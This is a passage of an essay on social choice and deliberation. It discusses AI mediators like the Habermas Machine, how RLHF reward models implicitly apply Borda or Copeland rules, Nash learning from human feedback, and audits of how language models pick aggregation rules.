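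We can't tell from Goyal and colleagues' data whether discussion makes preferences easier to aggregate. Rating a proposal at 7 doesn't rank it against its rivals. If discussion changes the order of people from least to most supportive of one proposal, that doesn't show that any of them now rank the proposals differently. The controls also got no briefing papers or experts, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole event rather than of discussion alone.

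### Polarisation and domination

Discussion can also cause problems unrelated to cycles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found that people who deliberate with the like-minded tend to become more extreme. Mixed groups are less predictable. Goyal and colleagues cite a review by Caluwaerts and co-authors of eighty papers, about half of which reported that deliberation increased polarisation and about half that it reduced it. The results conflict partly because researchers define polarisation in at least nine ways.

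Another worry is domination, in which a group drifts towards the opinions of its more privileged members. Robert Luskin and colleagues looked for domination and polarisation in twenty-one deliberative polls and reported in 2022 that neither was strong or regular. However, these polls used moderated groups with a random mix of members, a setting designed to prevent both.

People who stay silent in a discussion also tend to move towards the views they hear. Goyal and colleagues examined a third event, with 617 participants at American colleges and universities, and used a language model to classify 6,232 statements as for, against or neutral. On a typical topic, 28% of the people in a group said nothing. These silent members moved further towards a proposal when the speakers supported it more, by about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale for each extra point of the speakers' average support,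 measured from 0 to 2. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples, but raising new ideas made no detectable difference. There was no control group, and something else about a group may have moved both its speakers and its listeners. If the link is causal, a few confident speakers could change the views of a whole group even if nobody else spoke.

Neither problem necessarily makes preferences harder to aggregate. Suppose discussion drove the town's residents into two camps, with 51 ranking the buildings BCA and 49 ranking them ACB. The profile would be perfectly single-peaked, and counting first choices and pairwise majorities would both choose the pool. The park, everyone's second choice, would lose to it by two votes. If instead all 100 residents deferred to the most forceful speaker, any sensible rule would give that speaker's ranking. Aggregation is easy in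 both cases, but the residents who lost or gave way might have good reason to complain about how discussion made it easy.

### A better experiment

A decisive test would combine the full rankings of the older polls with the random assignment of the newer ones, and would use issues on which preferences are hard to aggregate. If only a few issues in a thousand produce a cycle, researchers who choose topics at random could run hundreds of polls without learning whether discussion removes cycles. They would do better to look for questions with many options, several dimensions and no Condorcet winner, or questions on which familiar rules produce different winners. Todd and Volić's online polls suggest that such questions aren't hard to find.

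Choosing issues this way makes a control group essential. A cycle often depends on narrow margins, so it may vanish when the same people answer again, even if they discussed nothing in between. Researchers could ask everyone to answer twice, with one group doing nothing in between, another reading the briefing papers, and a third reading them and then talking. They should let people report ties, so that they don't mistake greater decisiveness for a shift towards single-peaked preferences, and ask everyone again some months later. They could then compare how often each group had a cycle, how many rankings were single-peaked along the same line, and how often the main voting rules agreed.

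The discussions should also start differently in each group, to test whether the groups still arrive at the same line, and participants should say afterwards what they thought the choice was about. If each group settled on the line its chair had suggested, every group might have orderly preferences, but the town's combined preferences could still form a cycle.

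## Who chooses the rule? Evidence from AI systems that aggregate preferences

A chair who steers a discussion towards one line can influence the result before anyone votes. The residents' rankings don't determine which voting rule to use, so somebody has to choose one, and that choice gives them at least as much power over everyone else as the chair has.

The power to choose the rule is hard to study in a town meeting, which happens only once, but easier to study in AI systems that combine people's preferences. Developers either write a rule into the software or choose a training method that implies one, and researchers can then enter the same preferences repeatedly and observe the results.

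### An election among drafts

Some of these systems write a statement that a divided group might endorse. Michiel Bakker and co-authors built an early one in 2022 using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The system wrote several drafts, predicted how much each member would like them, and picked one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that Bakker's team tried different rules for combining these predictions, including the utilitarian sum and maximin. Both rules compare how much different people like a draft, so members may gain by exaggerating.

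A later system from Google DeepMind avoids the comparison by using only rankings. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works like this:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
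2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what she wrote.
4. A social choice rule combines the predicted rankings, and the best drafts go to the members.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too.

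The rule is the Schulze method or another with the same resistance to clones. That resistance matters because a language model often writes several nearly identical drafts, which could otherwise split the vote.

The system first runs a simulated election, in which software fills in the members' ballots, and then a second election, in which the members vote themselves. The researchers tested the parts of the system separately and found that the simulated election did the most to win the members' approval.

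The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups of six each had a member who acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus when the group preferred their statement, but they weren't professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

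In three further sets of groups, members chose the statement revised in response to criticism over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. To check that people didn't just prefer whatever came later, Tessler and colleagues had some later statements written without access to the criticisms, and members liked those less.

Members' own opinions also converged. The gap between the percentage of a group on the larger side of a question and the percentage on the smaller side grew by about eight points on average, and in the first set of groups the share of unanimous ones rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. However, opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so mediation in general may be the cause. The gap also grew in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the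 British population.

These results show that people liked the statements, but they can't show that the Schulze method was the right way to choose them, because measuring a group's approval already requires a way of combining its members' opinions. For example, the draft with the highest average rating might be one that some member hates.

### Who holds the lever?

The experiments also measured how much weight each side's opinions had in the statements. Where members disagreed, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Yet members' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

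Whether 0.36 is too much for a minority of 29% depends on what the statement is for. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the aggregation rule a "transparent lever" and point out that a designer could adjust it to amplify minority voices. The rule is easier to inspect than a human mediator's judgement, but the researchers chose it before the members arrived. A town that used such a system would need to decide who sets the rule and whether residents could object.

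The predicted ballots are a less visible source of power. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. These people would have as many votes as everyone else in the simulated election, but more of their ballots would be wrong. The researchers suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

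Group size raises a similar issue. The experiments used groups of about five. For 1,000 residents, the paper proposes 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, then combine the results. This would make each step easier to check, but how residents are assigned to tables could affect the result. Suppose nine residents sit at three tables. At two tables, residents favour the pool by 2 to 1, and at the third, all three oppose it. The pool wins at two of the three tables, although five of the nine residents are against it.

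Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never said discussion should be structured to produce consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that a system's target, training data and aggregation method all contain assumptions about what deliberation should achieve. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Members of these groups never spoke to one another directly.

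Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but all 100 of the town's residents might endorse a fair account of why they are divided between the library, the pool and the park, and they would still have to choose one.

### Several statements, or one built word by word

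A divided group can also publish more than one statement. Sara Fish and co-authors developed this idea under the name generative social choice. *Habermolt* (2026) describes their contribution as guarantees for choosing a slate of statements that represents people's written opinions proportionally. For instance, if 100 residents were publishing five statements, a like-minded group of 20 could expect one of the five to represent its view. This approach is better suited to reporting what residents think than to deciding on a single site.

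Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, point out a weakness in both generative social choice and the Habermas Machine. Generative social choice asks a language model for the statement that best meets some goal and assumes that the model finds it. The Habermas Machine holds a fair vote, but only on the drafts it has written. In both, the language model has a kind of agenda control because it determines which statements the group can consider.

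Their solution is to apply a fairness rule while the statement is being written. Each member has a stand-in, a language model that works from her written opinion and gives a probability to every possible next word. A high probability counts as approval. Suppose the statement so far reads "The town needs a", and there are two ways to continue:

| Next words | Dina's stand-in | Eli's stand-in | Sum | Lowest |
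|---|---|---|---|---|
| swimming pool | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.7** | 0.1 |
| meeting place | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | **0.3** |

A utilitarian would continue with "the pool". Blair and Larson use maximin, which picks "meeting place". Their method judges longer stretches of text than this, because a statement may need to say something controversial before adding the qualification that makes it acceptable. For groups willing to draw lots, they also derive a lottery over statements from the Nash product. Under this lottery, no subgroup could do better for its members by using only its proportional share of the probability.

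The researchers scored statements on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data by how badly each statement fitted the opinion of the member it suited least. Their best method averaged 2.87, where lower is better, compared with 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine built from an ordinary language model and 15.69 for the original. But their method is designed to minimise this same score, which comes from a language model. In a separate test with 42 people, such scores were only weakly related to people's own ratings of the statements. Some agenda control also remains, because a general language model still suggests the possible next words.

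The comparison mostly confirms that a system designed for maximin scores well on maximin. Designers who cared more about majorities could report a different measure and reach the opposite conclusion. Blair and Larson sensibly advise groups to treat the statements as material for further discussion, at least until people understand the methods better.

### A Borda count that nobody chose

The designers of these mediators knew they were choosing a rule, but developers can also adopt one without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people say which of two responses they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores every response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

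The usual method assumes that the probability of a person preferring response x to response y is

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and r(x) is the score of x. This is the Bradley–Terry model. It treats disagreement as random error around a shared judgement, as the epistemic view does. If people actually want different things, fitting the scores becomes a way of aggregating their preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which rule it amounts to. In an idealised case, where we know what share of people prefer x to y for every pair and each response can have any score, the scores rank the responses exactly as the Borda count does.

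The proof has three steps:

1. At the best fit, a small change to any one score can't improve the fit. Working out the derivative shows what this requires. For each response, the share of comparisons that the model predicts it will win, averaged over all its opponents, must equal the share it really wins.
2. The share it really wins, averaged over all opponents, is its Borda score on a different scale.
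3. The predicted share depends only on the response's own score and rises with it, in the same way for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

Suppose the town's 100 residents compare every pair of the three buildings as answers to the question "What should we build?", and their choices match their ballots. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.07 for the park, 0.03 for the pool and −0.09 for the library.

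| Comparison | Residents who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pool over park | 51% | 49% |
| Pool over library | 51% | 53% |
| Park over library | 56% | 54% |

The model gets each building's average right, but to do so it scores the park above the pool, even though a majority prefers the pool. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to recommend the park.

The gap between the top two scores is tiny, but training can magnify it. Developers control how strongly training pushes the chatbot toward high scores. If the chatbot starts by recommending the three buildings equally often, gentle training leads it to recommend the park about 36% of the time. Training 100 times as strong raises that to 98%, although the park leads the Borda count by only three points.

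A small change in preparing the data would make the pool win instead. Developers often replace the split of opinion on each pair of responses with the majority's answer, treating the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that the scores then rank responses by how many pairwise contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. Cleaning the data this way is therefore also a choice between two voting rules, one that people have disagreed about since the eighteenth century.

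Real reward models don't follow the Borda count exactly, because they have to score responses they have never seen. They score them using features that responses share, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. Ge and co-authors proved that this can violate even weak Pareto. For some sets of preferences, a model that adds up weighted features gives the higher score to a response that everyone ranked lower, which no standard voting rule does.

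### Five versions of the pool

Language models easily produce the clones that can change the result of a Borda count, because they can give the same answer in different words, in a different order or at greater length. Suppose the chatbot has written the pool answer in five slightly different ways, and residents who compare two of these are evenly split. Each version then gets 302 votes in total, including 50 from each contest against another version. The park gets 301, so the pool now has the highest reward, even though no resident has changed her mind about any building.

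The pool gained because its narrow majority over the park now counts five times, while the park's larger majority over the library still counts once. Five versions of the park would also make the pool win, for the same reason. The ranking therefore depends on what the chatbot happened to write as well as on what people prefer.

Halpern and colleagues describe work by Procaccia and co-authors, who proved that standard reward learning has this problem and proposed a remedy. They place all possible responses in a space where similar ones are close together. They then weight each response in the data by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any of the others in the data. Five near-copies share one region, so each counts for about a fifth as much, and the park leads again.

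This remedy works only once somebody has decided which options count as similar. Residents who want to swim in January might see an indoor pool and an open-air pool as two options, while those who only care about the cost might see them as two versions of one. The remedy therefore moves part of the choice from the voting rule to the measure of distance between options, where residents are less likely to notice it.

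### Doing without a single score

A single score for each option can't represent a majority cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the two-thirds majorities of Condorcet's original cycle as an example. To predict a two-thirds majority, the Bradley–Terry model needs a gap of log 2, or about 0.69, between the two options' scores. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08, but they always add up to zero because the cycle ends at the score where it began.

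They also show that a reward model that makes finer distinctions between responses can make this worse. A crude model doesn't rank responses it can't distinguish. A finer one fits individual comparisons better but exposes more cycles, which no score can fit.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycles. They also show that, with at least three people, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The second result assumes that people's rankings vary at random around the quality of each response, and that differences in quality stay within fixed limits. Real voters' rankings produce far fewer cycles than random ones, but a chatbot could answer a question in millions of ways, so cycles may still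 occur.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps the pairwise comparisons. It sets up a game between two chatbots, which each win by giving the answer that more people would prefer to the other's. For a single question with a fixed list of answers, the solution is a maximal lottery, so the chatbot would vary its answer when majority preferences form a cycle, but would always recommend the pool to the town. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, although near-copies can.

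Liu and colleagues present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, since the chatbot doesn't settle on one answer when there is no Condorcet winner. That is true when majority preferences form a cycle, but in the town, 49 residents prefer the library to the pool and the chatbot would never mention the library. The lottery depends on whether majority preferences are inconsistent, which has little to do with how large or unhappy the minority is.

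Nash learning also has a welfarist argument in its favour. Suppose each person makes one comparison and is more likely to choose correctly for herself when she has more at stake. Gölz and co-authors proved that no method then has lower distortion (the worst-case loss of total welfare) than Nash learning. When people's choices follow their preferences closely, reward learning's worst case is at least about twice as bad. This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning if the aim is to maximise total welfare, but not if the priority is the worst-off.

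The questions developers ask can rule out some options from the start. One comparison per person doesn't show how strongly people feel, so a developer who wanted to protect them from answers they hate would lack the information to do so. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, say that the standard method "largely sidesteps" the question of how to combine preferences. They propose that developers estimate each person's preferences separately and then choose a rule for combining them. The developer would still make that choice, but would make it openly. The rule could maximise total welfare, limit the harm to any person or group, or follow the preferences of one randomly chosen person. These options rest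 on the assumption that people value the same measurable features by different amounts.

### When nobody names a rule

People can also give a chatbot their preferences and ask it what to do, and it then has to notice whether those preferences are enough to determine an answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on some questions that the available preferences answered and some that they didn't. For example, if we know only that a resident ranks the library first, the pool second and the park third, we can't tell whether she would rather have the library alone or both the pool and the park. On comparisons of this kind, all four models almost always chose the set containing the person's favourite, even when the other set was much larger.

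The models were much less accurate on questions without an answer, and in several settings they almost never recognised that a question had none. It made little difference to count a response as correct if it openly stated its assumption. On other tasks, some models made the opposite mistake and reported that two options couldn't be compared when the stated preferences did imply an order. Offering "not enough information" as an answer often helped, but one model then chose it too much. The study covered single preferences, counts and matching problems, but didn't test voting rules.

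An audit published in August 2026 comes closer to the town's problem. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three newer models the ratings of two people who had to choose one of five options together. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the option whose lower rating was highest. One case looked like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
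| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

A utilitarian chooses option C, while a supporter of maximin chooses option D. Du tested AI models on 600 such conflicts with invented ratings and 600 with real film ratings, using three sets of instructions for each. When the request didn't mention how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option between 93% and 98% of the time and seldom left the choice of rule to the users.

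When the request told the models to leave the choice of rule to the users, they almost never recommended anything. They explained which approach led to which option and asked which one the user wanted. This mostly shows that they followed instructions. When both people had the same favourite, the models usually still recommended it, so they hadn't simply stopped helping. The models could therefore recognise that the result depended on the rule, but by default they usually chose a rule themselves.

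When the request let the model choose the approach, all three models always recommended something, but their recommendations differed. The table gives the share of recommendations that matched the highest total. Nearly all the others matched maximin.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ratings, approach not mentioned | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Invented ratings, model chooses | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
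| Film ratings, approach not mentioned | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, model chooses | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When Du named one of the two rules, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials, so the differences don't come from bad arithmetic. The models don't seem to have settled principles either. Asking exactly the same question twice changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Two people who let a chatbot settle their dispute may therefore get a different result if they switch chatbots or ask again.

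We can't tell from these results whether C or D is the fairer choice. If all three models had always picked the highest total, we would have learned something about how companies train chatbots, but a supporter of maximin would have no reason to change her mind. The audit also tested only two rules, both of which assume that one person's 4 means the same as another's, and it included no rule that uses rankings alone.

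It does support one practical recommendation, that a chatbot should say when the result depends on the rule and let the people affected choose. In the example, though, the model puts its question to "you", who rated C at 1 and D at 4. That person has an obvious reason to favour maximin, and the other has one to favour the total. Letting the users choose is fair only if both have a say, and they may disagree about the rule for the same reasons they disagreed about the options.
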